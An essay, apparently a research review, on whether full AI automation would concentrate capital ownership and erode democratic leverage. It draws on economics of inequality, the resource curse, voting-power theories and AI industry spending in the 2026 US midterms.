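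The model also leaves out inequality between owners and workers, because it has a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. That household loses nothing when income moves from wages to profits, but real households own very different amounts of capital.

### Who owns capital now

Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth once their debts are counted. If everyone's wealth were a share of one fund that owned all the world's capital, full automation would make incomes before redistribution as unequal as wealth is now, raising their Gini coefficient to 0.75. The highest national income Gini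 on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

That would be the mild case, because people own different kinds of capital. Housing is about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house is of little use to an automated economy. Its value comes from the building and from being near other people, while the land itself may be worth very little. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and the pasture would be more useful for robot factories.

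Company shares are the property most likely to gain, and few people have many of them. In 2023, American households held publicly traded shares in these proportions:

| Households by wealth | Share of public stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

Nobody seems to have estimated the Gini coefficient for share ownership directly, but Trammell and Patel infer from these totals that it is well over 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares of any kind. Ownership of private companies, which include many AI start-ups, is even more concentrated. These companies now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell and Patel expect that share to keep growing, because an AI company's value lies largely in technology that outsiders can't inspect, and only large investors can afford to investigate it.

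On average, an American in the poorer half owns about a fiftieth of the stock they would have if the market were divided equally. Such unequal ownership is the best answer to an argument from Mechanize, an automation start-up whose business is replacing workers. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages may fall below what it takes to stay alive, but expect most people to be far better off anyway because people also earn income from investments.

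Small savings might go further than that suggests, though. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a debate from June 2026, Trammell points out that an economy productive enough to replace most workers would probably also pay very high returns and make most goods much cheaper, so modest savings could support a lot of spending. Trammell also expresses less concern there about private markets than the essay did. Privately held companies account for well under 20% of the value of sizeable American companies, the leading AI companies seemed likely to list their shares before long, and AI may make listing cheaper.

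Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, adds in the same debate that it isn't settled who will capture the gains. Most of the benefit of electricity went to the people and firms that used it, while much of the benefit of social media went to the platforms. If AI turns out like electricity, anyone with a broad index fund will have a stake in it, but the 42% who own no shares would need somebody to give them a stake.

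### How gaps in wealth would grow

If everybody saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level, which Trammell and Patel suggest would be a Gini coefficient of 0.95. But they think inequality would probably keep rising, because the rich are likely to go on saving a larger share of their income and earning higher returns.

Small differences in returns compound into large differences in wealth. If one family's fortune grows by 10% a year and another's by 8%, the ratio between them doubles in about 38 years. If an automated economy grows so fast that the returns are 50% and 40%, the ratio doubles in about ten years and grows more than thirtyfold in fifty years.

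The second calculation assumes that the gap between the two returns widens as they rise. If the returns were 50% and 48%, still two points apart, the ratio would take about 52 years to double, longer than in the first case. So fast growth doesn't by itself speed up divergence when the cause is better investment advice worth a couple of points a year. It does when the cause is a difference in saving. If two people earn a 10% return, and one spends half of it while the other reinvests it all, the ratio of their wealth doubles every 15 years. At a 50% return, it doubles in under four years.

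Several features of the present economy interrupt this process, and full automation would remove them. Young people without property can work and save. New founders overtake people with inherited wealth because a company's first employees share in its growth along with its investors. If AI systems do the founding, all of that growth goes to the systems' owners. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones for about 75 years because they had many workers who became much more productive with imported machines. They could no longer catch up this way under full automation. Natural resources would be a poor replacement, since they bring in only about 5% of the world's income.

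The remaining check on the concentration of wealth would be heirs who squander their money. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to guard against that with trusts that pay out slowly, and point out that a family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Most things would eventually belong to people who started rich, saved nearly everything, took the right amount of risk and limited what their descendants could spend. Charitable foundations might also be among the owners. American law makes a foundation spend at least 5% of its assets each year, but one earning 50% could do that and still grow quickly.

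All of this assumes that nobody intervenes. Trammell and Patel want governments to intervene with a steep, worldwide tax on capital. They think the outcome is avoidable, but that markets won't prevent it on their own.

### Would labour's share really go to zero?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but sees a large gap between a rising share and a share of 100%. For the share to reach 100%, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people had any advantage, or capital would have to keep growing without limit until it dwarfed whatever workers earned.

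Unlimited growth is hard to sustain because investors add machines only while the next one will earn enough to cover the value it loses, plus the 3 to 5% a year that Albrecht estimates they require for waiting. Rapid progress makes AI better at replacing people, but it also makes last year's equipment obsolete. If cutting-edge hardware loses 30% of its value each year, growth continues only if a new machine returns at least 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If returns ever drop below that level, investment only replaces what wears out. Albrecht can imagine capital's share stopping at 60 or 70%, with wages still an important source of income.

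In the worked example, the outcome depends on the return investors require. With an elasticity of 2, the return on an extra unit of capital starts at 33% and falls towards 11%, but never below it. If investors require 10%, they never stop investing, and capital's share rises towards 100%. If they require 15%, they stop when capital has grown about 33-fold, with capital's share at 74%. The exact percentages apply only to this example, but any economy in which machines easily replace people could end either way.

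One reply is that progress that makes old machines obsolete also makes new ones more productive. If AI tripled what any mix of capital and labour could produce, the floor in the example would rise from 11% to 33%, and a hurdle that had stopped investment might no longer do so. Another, from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Dos Capital*, is that Albrecht asks how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it has already done so. This is a little unfair, since Albrecht is writing about the transition to that world, which could take decades and which Trammell and Patel mostly skip.

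Albrecht is right that zero is an extreme case, but that may not matter much for the argument about power. At a capital share of 74%, owners receive nearly three times as much as all workers combined, up from half as much.

### Would people still pay for people?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, raises a different objection, based on what customers want. He doubts that work will run out. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later about 1% did, because people had found new things to do for each other. In *AI and the Human Condition*, Thompson applies this reasoning to a world of capable robots. He thinks that a perfect gift from a robot will impress nobody, and that people will still want human lovers, artists and podcasters because they are human.

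Imas's *What will be scarce?* gives an economic mechanism for the idea. When a product becomes cheap, people have money left over, and as they get richer they want different things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that this effect of rising income accounts for over 75% of the historical shift of spending and work between agriculture, manufacturing and services. The next shift would be to the "relational sector", where the person who provides the service is part of what the customer is buying. Imas includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, and counts nearly 50 million Americans already doing such work.

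Some experimental evidence comes from Imas and Graelin Mandel, who had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but that of an AI-generated print by only 21%, apparently because buyers regard anything made by AI as easy to reproduce. This is far from showing that patients will pay extra for a human nurse in 2060.

Trammell agrees with more of this than one might expect. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell's follow-up to the essay with Patel, includes a small example in which human services end up with nearly all spending. A person's satisfaction is:

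u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is now the amount of machine-made goods that the person consumes, and L the amount of human services. In this formula, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. Suppose the supply of human services is limited to one unit per person, and prices reflect what the last unit of each thing is worth to the buyer. As people get more machine-made goods, an extra unit is worth less to them, so they spend a larger share of their money on human services. That share is 9% when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person, 52% when there are five, and 99% when there are ten.

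Standard models leave out this possibility, according to Trammell, because they treat all goods as one "output" and assume that the rich and the poor divide their budgets in the same way. Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero eventually, mainly because people will not run out of other things to want. Some goods, such as natural beaches, stay scarce without any human work in them. Buyers value armies, lawyers and advertisers largely for outdoing someone else's, so they may never have enough of them. Some people would spend without limit on a longer life. Human services also take time. Many passengers already prefer a driverless taxi, and Trammell suspects that rich ones wouldn't take a human-driven ride even if it were free.

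In Patel's debate, Trammell makes the historical case by imagining an economist in Mongolia several centuries ago. Knowing only the goods of the time, the economist might have predicted that as Mongolians grew richer, they would tire of horses, yoghurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy. In the United States today, arts, entertainment and recreation make up about 1.1% of GDP, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%.

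Imas replies that a better comparison than singers is a doctor whose paperwork, phone calls and perhaps diagnoses pass to machines, but whose patients will pay to hear bad news from a person. Many ordinary jobs may include some work that people would pay a human to do. Korinek and Suh allow for similar jobs, which they call "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines were able to do everything. Whether there would be enough is an open question because, according to Imas, nobody has measured, job by job, how much more people would pay to keep a human involved.

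The two economists disagree less than their exchange suggests. Imas concedes that labour's share may well shrink and claims only that it will remain substantial. Trammell describes a limit that might be very far off, and leaves open whether wages would rise or fall before then. The historical evidence favours Imas for the next few decades, since earlier predictions of the end of work have all failed so far. Over a longer period, if most income goes to a small number of owners, the demand for human company depends on their tastes. Most very rich people do eventually spend their money or give it away. But fortunes grow fastest for those who would rather build another data centre than hire another chef, and a handful of them could come to own most of the economy. Imas had no answer when Patel and Trammell pressed this point.

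### Would property rights last?

The argument assumes that owning shares will continue to mean what it means now. Zvi lists the conditions that Trammell and Patel rely on but mostly leave unstated. People have to remain the main owners of capital, they have to keep making sensible decisions about it when machines are far cleverer than they are, and the law has to respect private claims of any size, including the claims to galaxies that Trammell and Patel discuss when they look far ahead. Zvi grants that extreme inequality would then follow by "basic math", but considers the conditions absurd. Thompson similarly finds it odd that such capable machines would still obey the property law of 2025.

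Trammell and Patel could fairly answer that they set out only to explore what follows if Piketty's model comes true. The objection is also strong against predictions about the year 2150 but much weaker against predictions about the 2030s, when courts, land registries and police forces will presumably still work. If AI replaces most workers early, the largest fortunes would pull away from the rest in that earlier period.

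The collapse of property rights would not necessarily help people who owned nothing, either. Voters might redistribute the largest fortunes, but a ruling party or a general might seize and keep them, which would still leave wealth concentrated. AI systems might also end up with the property, as Zvi expects, and that would be claim B.

Zvi doesn't regard inequality as a problem in itself. A person with a thousand times today's income, no fear of old age and a safe place to live has little reason to mind that somebody else owns the Andromeda galaxy. But Zvi does take seriously the worry that enough money turns into power over everyone else. If voters still controlled their governments, Zvi would expect them to tax or confiscate the largest fortunes long before that happened. If voters had lost that control, the owners could decide how much to give away.

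## Would governments still answer to people whose work they do not need?

Whether voters could keep control of their governments depends partly on how they got it. According to the leverage theory of democracy, rulers shared power because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and people who got nothing in return could cause serious trouble. If that is right, AI that could do the work and the fighting would remove much of the reason for sharing power.

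### Why the rich gave up their monopoly on the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, try to explain why the rich agreed to give the vote to a poor majority that would probably tax them. The rich could have handed out money until the protests died down, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that nobody would have believed the payments would continue once the danger had passed. The vote is much harder to take back, so it worked as a guarantee.

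Some invented numbers show how their model works. Suppose 80% of people are poor and earn 10 a year, and the other 20% earn 85, which makes the average 25. A 40% tax, shared equally among everyone, would raise a poor person's income to 16. A revolution would destroy 55% of the country's assets and leave the poor to share the rest, about 14 each a year. The poor would therefore rather revolt than stay at 10, but they would not want to revolt if they had the vote and could get 16 through the tax.

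They can't revolt whenever they like. In any year there is a probability q that an opportunity comes, perhaps because of a slump or a lost war. If the rich keep power and pay only in those years, a poor person who has the chance to revolt now can expect the equivalent of this yearly income by staying at home:

10 + 6 × [1 − β(1 − q)]

The 6 is what the tax adds to a poor person's income, and β is how much people value next year's income compared with this year's, say 0.95. If opportunities come one year in ten, the formula gives 10.9, well short of 14, so the rich have to extend the vote. If they come nine years in ten, it gives 15.4, and the rich can keep power by paying the tax each time. The rich can avoid extending the vote only if opportunities come in at least about 65% of years.

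In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites extend the vote when the threat of revolution is occasional, but offer only welfare payments when it is constant. They use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state from Bismarck, while Britain, with a weaker labour movement, got a wider franchise.

In the model, concessions could also end abruptly. If a revolution in the example destroyed 70% of the country's assets instead of 55%, each poor person would get about 9.4, less than they already have. The rich would then have no reason to offer anything. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in explaining its economics prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, makes the same point about elites who can answer a revolt with strong force. Automated police might provide that force.

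The Academy also considers a version in which both sides can make binding promises. The elite then never extends the vote, however dangerous the threat of revolt. Instead, it gives up its heavy taxes, while everyone else agrees not to revolt and pays the elite an agreed sum, which leaves it richer than it would be under democracy. Trammell and Patel think it may be much easier to commit an AI system to a policy than to commit a person. If so, a binding deal could one day replace the vote, and people with little power to cause trouble would have little to bargain with.

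Nineteenth-century history supports the model fairly well. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed two decades of riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Sweden adopted full parliamentary government in 1918, during an economic crisis and while revolutions were under way in Russia and Germany. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Enlightenment ideas were the main cause, since educated Swedes and Germans had read the same books as the British and French, but their countries democratised much later. They accept that changing values were the main reason British women got the vote, so leverage can't be the whole explanation.

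The theory explains recent cases less well. Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, looked at transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over distribution in just over half of them. Aleman and Yang, using worldwide data from 1970 to 1999, found that demands for redistribution were not enough to explain transitions, which depended mainly on large opposition movements. These findings weaken the part of the theory about conflict between rich and poor but support the part about people's ability to cause trouble.

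von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of explanations for democracy, doubts that fear of revolt was the main driver at all, partly because countries whose citizens own many guns are no more likely to be democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat. The German elite gave way in 1918 when the economy was collapsing and army units were themselves in revolt.

### Soldiers and taxes

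Rulers also had foreign enemies. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compares European states to protection rackets. A king who wanted to defeat his rivals needed an army and taxes to pay for it. Raising taxes required officials, courts and, in time, bargains with the people who paid. Labaree (2021), in *The State as Organized Crime*, stresses that these institutions were a by-product of kings trying to win wars, not of any attempt to build modern states.

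Tilly contrasts these states with newer ones that got their weapons and military training from abroad. Their rulers had less need to bargain at home, and their armies often came to overshadow every other institution. A government that could buy an automated army might be in a similar position.

Conscription gave ordinary people another advantage. Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue in *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) that when states replaced mercenaries with mass armies, from the late eighteenth century, elites began providing public services and taking less for themselves so that people would be willing to fight. Von Knebel notes that many European countries also passed universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars.

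Western countries, though, went on holding elections after they cut their armies, which suggests that their governments did not answer to people only because they needed soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) traces the size of armies in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, and precision weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth. So people can lose one kind of leverage without losing the vote, at least for a few decades, although citizens in these countries were still doing the work and paying taxes.

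### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) ask what would happen if people lost all these kinds of leverage at once. They take the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor and badly governed populations. A rentier state, which lives on income from such resources, has little financial reason to educate its people or keep them healthy. They expect states and companies that live on income from AI to treat people the same way.

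In this scenario, companies first stop hiring junior staff because AI is cheaper, then lay off people at higher and higher levels. Next, money becomes more powerful. At present, an investor with a billion dollars has to find talented people, who are rare, hard to judge, and often care more about their own projects than the investor's. With AI, the investor could run as many copies of a brilliant researcher as the money would pay for, and none would prefer to work on something else.

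Drago and Laine think this would freeze social mobility. Like Trammell and Patel, they expect the people who are rich when AI replaces human work to stay on top, along with their heirs. They imagine people explaining status by saying "my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI". They think AI would also stop people from gaining influence by making scientific discoveries or writing important books.

Governments change last. They have built schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Once the money comes from AI companies, governments lose that reason to build them. Drago and Laine accept that parents may well always want human teachers, but argue that nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools. A government that taxed its AI companies heavily to support everyone else might also fall behind countries that let theirs reinvest the money.

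Drago and Laine expect the curse to be stronger than the one that afflicts oil states. Oil runs out, which gives even a dictator some reason to develop the rest of the economy. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, and AI might do those jobs too.

The claim about mobility is probably too strong. Drago and Laine argue that political action is unlikely to reduce inequality much, relying on *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes past reductions to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. But Acemoglu and Robinson report that the Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901 without any of these. They attribute the fall to redistribution after the franchise widened and to a growing number of skilled workers, though the second cause would not be available under full automation. Drago and Laine also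 concede that politics may stay open to newcomers, because most voters will want human politicians. If it does, people without capital could still gain political office and help decide how much capital people may keep.

Trammell and Patel credit the argument about democracy to Garfinkel, who made it in 2021. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and for nearly all of that time most of them were dictatorships, so two centuries of spreading democracy may not be a permanent change. Garfinkel uses Acemoglu and Robinson's later work to explain why democracy spread. Landowners had a lot to fear from voters, who could easily divide up an estate. Factories were harder to divide, and their owners could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefited from the schools that voters wanted, and had more to fear from crowds in the cities.

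Full automation would reverse most of this. Educating people would no longer make owners richer, machines could put down protests, and a large class living on benefits would have good reason to vote for larger ones. Garfinkel thinks democracy will probably decline over the coming centuries. According to von Knebel's review, AI also removes a traditional weakness of dictatorships such as the Soviet Union, whose central planners could never process enough information.

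### How well does the comparison with oil hold up?

The political scientist Michael Ross gave the resource curse its best-known statistical support in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. The more a country depended on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be, even after Ross allowed for differences in income. Ross found some evidence for three explanations. Governments with oil money could tax lightly and buy support, they could spend more on security forces, and their people were slower to move into the education and skilled jobs that often lead to demands for a vote.

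Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Weak institutions may keep a country from developing other industries, which leaves it dependent on oil, and may also make it a dictatorship. Oil and dictatorship would then occur together even if oil did not cause dictatorship. To avoid this problem, Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using records that go back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and in many tests countries became slightly more democratic.

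Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies took much of the profit for most of that period, and that governments captured it only after the nationalisations of the 1970s. They found that oil has made transitions to democracy less likely since then. If they're right, the curse depends on the government having its own supply of money. A government that had to tax private AI companies would lack such a supply and would depend on the companies instead of the public.

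Oil-rich governments also behave very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned a little over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Oman built up its public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, the figure fell only from 263 to 109.

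Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers paid people off because they faced a credible threat of revolt. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could weaken such threats, which would give rulers less reason to do the same. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who pays people off can later return to repression. Von Knebel is a little less pessimistic and expects that some autocrats would still provide basic services to keep people content, as the Gulf states do, which might make their dictatorships the most stable of all.

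Norway is the encouraging case. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. The United States and most of Europe would enter the age of AI with established elections and courts, so they should have a better chance of staying democratic than the average oil state.

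But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue. The rest comes largely from an ordinary economy in which Norwegians work, and the state still needs them as nurses, engineers and soldiers. Even Saudi Arabia, whose government gets 75% of its revenue from oil, needs people to pump it. No oil state has been able to do without human work, so these cases can't show what would happen if a state could.

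### How much of the government's money comes from work?

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If these governments' sources of revenue began to look more like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's, Drago and Laine would see that as a sign of the curse.

The American federal government still depends heavily on taxing work. According to the Congressional Budget Office, it collected about $4.9 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year, including $2.4 trillion from individual income taxes, $1.7 trillion from payroll taxes and $0.5 trillion from corporate income tax. Some of the individual income tax falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits. If we assume that roughly two-thirds of it falls on pay, taxes on work raise about $3.3 trillion, or two-thirds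 of the total.

Suppose total pay fell by half. The government would lose about $1.65 trillion a year, a third of its revenue, but it would recover some of that through other taxes on the money employers no longer paid in wages. Americans earn roughly $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so pay would fall by about $6 trillion. If all of that became company profits, taxed at the full corporate rate of 21%, the government would collect an extra $1.3 trillion and be short by only about $0.4 trillion, or 8% of its revenue.

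That estimate is optimistic, because companies can use deductions or report their profits abroad, and competition might turn much of the saving into lower prices. If only half of the $6 trillion became taxable profit, the gap would be about $1 trillion, a fifth of all revenue. Spending would also rise. If pay had halved because half of America's roughly 160 million workers had lost their jobs, giving each person who lost a job $20,000 a year would cost $1.6 trillion. But an economy with that much automation might have grown a lot, which would make all of this easier to pay for.

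So a rich country could probably still finance itself, but would depend on different taxpayers. In the optimistic case, corporate tax would provide nearly 40% of federal revenue, a larger share than Norway gets from oil. Most of it might come from a few very large companies, which could bargain with the government in ways that 160 million employees, whose tax is deducted from their pay, cannot. The companies could threaten to invest elsewhere and spend heavily on lobbying.

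### Would voters tax idle fortunes?

People without jobs would still have votes. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an earlier version of Drago and Laine's chapter on mobility, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that they might use those votes more aggressively than they do now. Voters who oppose wealth taxes today may do so because the economy needs entrepreneurs, but they may be less generous to "immortal unemployed plutocrats" whose fortunes grow without any effort. If taxes kept the return on capital below the growth rate of the economy, wealth would eventually even out. He considers such government intervention "pretty likely".

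Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work, and full automation would remove that reason. People also tend to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than high pay.

However, voters may do less to redistribute wealth than expected. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy does not consistently reduce after-tax inequality. Alexander admits that well-known politicians and economists have campaigned hard for a wealth tax and lost. Still, most voters had wages during those campaigns, and a majority with no income besides redistribution would have a much stronger reason to push for it.

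If fortunes are easy to tax and nobody can claim to have earned them, voters will want to take more, and the rich will have more to gain from getting rid of elections. Garfinkel's argument conflicts with Alexander's on this point, although both start from the same facts. In a 2001 extension of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites can take power back in a coup, and high taxes make them more likely to try.

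Owners might tolerate democracy if they could move their capital out of its reach. Von Knebel draws on the political scientist Carles Boix, who argues that mobile capital made democracy safer because voters couldn't tax it too heavily. Von Knebel expects AI wealth to be fairly immobile, like oil, and therefore worth fighting over. Trammell and Patel expect it to be mobile. A data centre can't move, but at a 100% return, an investor who started with equal amounts in two countries and put all new investment into one would have twice as much there within a year.

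Voters can tax capital that is hard to move, but its owners then have a motive to take away the vote. If capital is easy to move, the rich have less reason to attack democracy, but voters can't raise much tax from it unless other countries cooperate.

### Who would the machines obey?

Alexander's reply therefore depends on elections continuing to decide who governs. Governments might ensure this by requiring AI systems to obey them ahead of the companies that made them. Alexander suggests that an early, polite letter from the White House might be enough to get companies to write this into their models' instructions. Alternatively, several AI companies, or many smaller users of open models, could balance one another, so that no group was strong enough to overthrow the state.

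That would protect a government from a company, but it would not protect voters from their government. A president who had lost an election could give orders to the same obedient systems. To protect voters, automated forces would have to refuse unlawful orders, including those from the head of state, and someone other than the head of state would have to decide which orders were unlawful. Human soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd. The designers of a robot army would have to build in the ability to refuse, and the people paying for the army might not want it.

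Trammell and Patel have a different reason for hope. They accept that people may no longer be needed for production, but point out that power can also come from the ability to destroy things. AI may spread that ability widely, for example by helping more people engineer a virus. They don't want workers to blackmail the rich with biological weapons, but they argue that real power needn't disappear along with jobs, and that a society might find ways to keep it widely shared without putting the world at risk. They compare this to exercise, which people once got through work and some began getting at the gym when work became less physical.

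The problem is harder than the comparison suggests. A general strike puts pressure on a government because millions of people take part, so the pressure roughly reflects how many people are angry. A single angry person could release a home-made virus, and it would kill the poor as readily as the rich. It would also give the government a strong reason to increase surveillance, which most voters would probably support. If weapons of this kind became common, governments might have to satisfy small violent groups before the majority.

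Less destructive disruption would suit a democracy better. Crowds can block roads and surround data centres, and Aleman and Yang's results suggest that mass movements have mattered most in recent transitions. Von Knebel mentions predictions that autonomous drones will become widely available outside governments within about two decades, which might make repression harder again. But dangerous people would have them too, and a wealthy state could probably afford many more than its opponents.

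Established democracies have a good record of surviving. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds that from 1920 to 2019, democracies whose institutions had begun to weaken survived more often than they collapsed, and that economic development was the strongest protection. But governments and employers in every rich democracy of that century needed most people's work, so the record doesn't show whether wealth or the need for workers protected democracy. AI should make rich countries richer, but that may not protect their democracies if most people's work is no longer needed.

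Voters' bargaining power may depend heavily on the order in which machines take over different jobs. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office workers well before robots can do most physical work, and policing a city is physical work. For some years, a country might have very high unemployment and a police force made up mostly of people, many with relatives who had lost their jobs. Voters would probably never have a stronger reason to demand a share of the new wealth, and the government would still need human officers to enforce a refusal. Once machines could replace those officers, voters would find it much harder to win any share they hadn't already secured.

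## Does great wealth already buy political power?

Owners of automated companies would have little reason to abolish elections if they could already buy the policies they wanted. Claim A depends on some such link between wealth and government decisions. Political scientists have looked for this link mostly in the United States, which has good polling data and few limits on private election spending.

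### How often do the rich get their way?

The best-known results come from Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to national policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

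Gilens and Page used a statistical method called regression to estimate how much middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and organised interest groups each influence policy, holding the others constant. Middle-income opinion had almost no effect, while affluent people and interest groups, especially business groups, had substantial influence. Middle-income opinion still predicts policy fairly well on its own, because the three groups often want the same things. When only a fifth of affluent people supported a change, it happened about 18% of the time, compared with about 45% when four-fifths did.

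The conclusion of several writers that America is an oligarchy goes too far, as Winship argues in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes*. The opinions of the two income groups have a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect, and neither group's opinions predict policy very well. Even when four-fifths of affluent Americans wanted a policy change, they got it less than half the time.

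*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, instead counts how often each group gets its way. It finds that the rich and the middle agree more than 90% of the time, and that the rich win 53% of the time when they disagree. There are fewer than 180 such disagreements, and if a fair coin had settled each one, a split at least that uneven would occur at least 40% of the time. On the University of Michigan's CPS Blog, Wlezien also calls the outcome of such disagreements "still a coin flip".

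But a win rate near 50% doesn't show how many wins come from the government doing nothing. Suppose the two groups disagree about 100 proposals, and each group wants half of them. If the government adopts 19 of the 50 that the rich want and 16 of the 50 that the middle wants, the rich win 53 times, because they get 19 changes they want and 34 changes they oppose fail. Most wins for either group come from government inaction. If AI replaced most workers, inaction would usually suit the owners, while everyone else would need new taxes and benefits.

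Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, looked at issues on which the middle class and the affluent had different levels of support. Policy still ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. This can happen when both groups rank proposals in the same order. For example, if one bill has the support of 70% of the middle class and 60% of the affluent, and another has the support of 40% and 30%, a politician who listens only to the affluent will still prefer the bill that the middle class prefers.

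So middle-income Americans may often get what they want without having much influence, because richer Americans want the same thing. The argument about AI concerns what happens when the two groups disagree, and the evidence on that comes from a small number of cases.

This research also covers a much broader group than billionaires. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, points out that most such studies define the affluent as the top 10 or 20% by income, because polls rarely ask about wealth and there are almost no data on the richest 1%. Neither Gilens and Page nor their critics have measured how often the owners of large companies get the policies they want.

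### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Elections have also changed since 2002. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court removed limits on independent election spending by corporations. Much of the money now goes to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and their leading executives and investors gave over $180 million before the November 2026 midterms to super PACs and to groups that conceal their donors.

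The donors wanted different policies. Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, wants binding safety rules for the leading AI companies. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit in the Public First network, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) notes that the company barred the use of its donations on elections.

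People who had made their money from AI funded super PACs on both sides of the debate over AI rules. By Gage's count, those on the industry's side spent $27.9 million on the campaigns, and those that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly higher total from another tracker, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

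The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bores lost despite having more money spent in support than in opposition, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views.

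After that, the industry's donors became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reported that even the biggest tycoons were holding back because their money might hurt their candidates more than it helped. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million unspent.

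The network's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Gage counts two more defeats for the network in competitive races, in Montana and North Carolina. The network's victories came almost entirely in safe seats.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, says that the industry's groups failed while pro-safety groups "won big". The first claim is fair, but the second is overstated. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered more than its money. Two smaller groups try to make AI money a liability for politicians. Every candidate they targeted lost in November, but all except one were Republicans,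 in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

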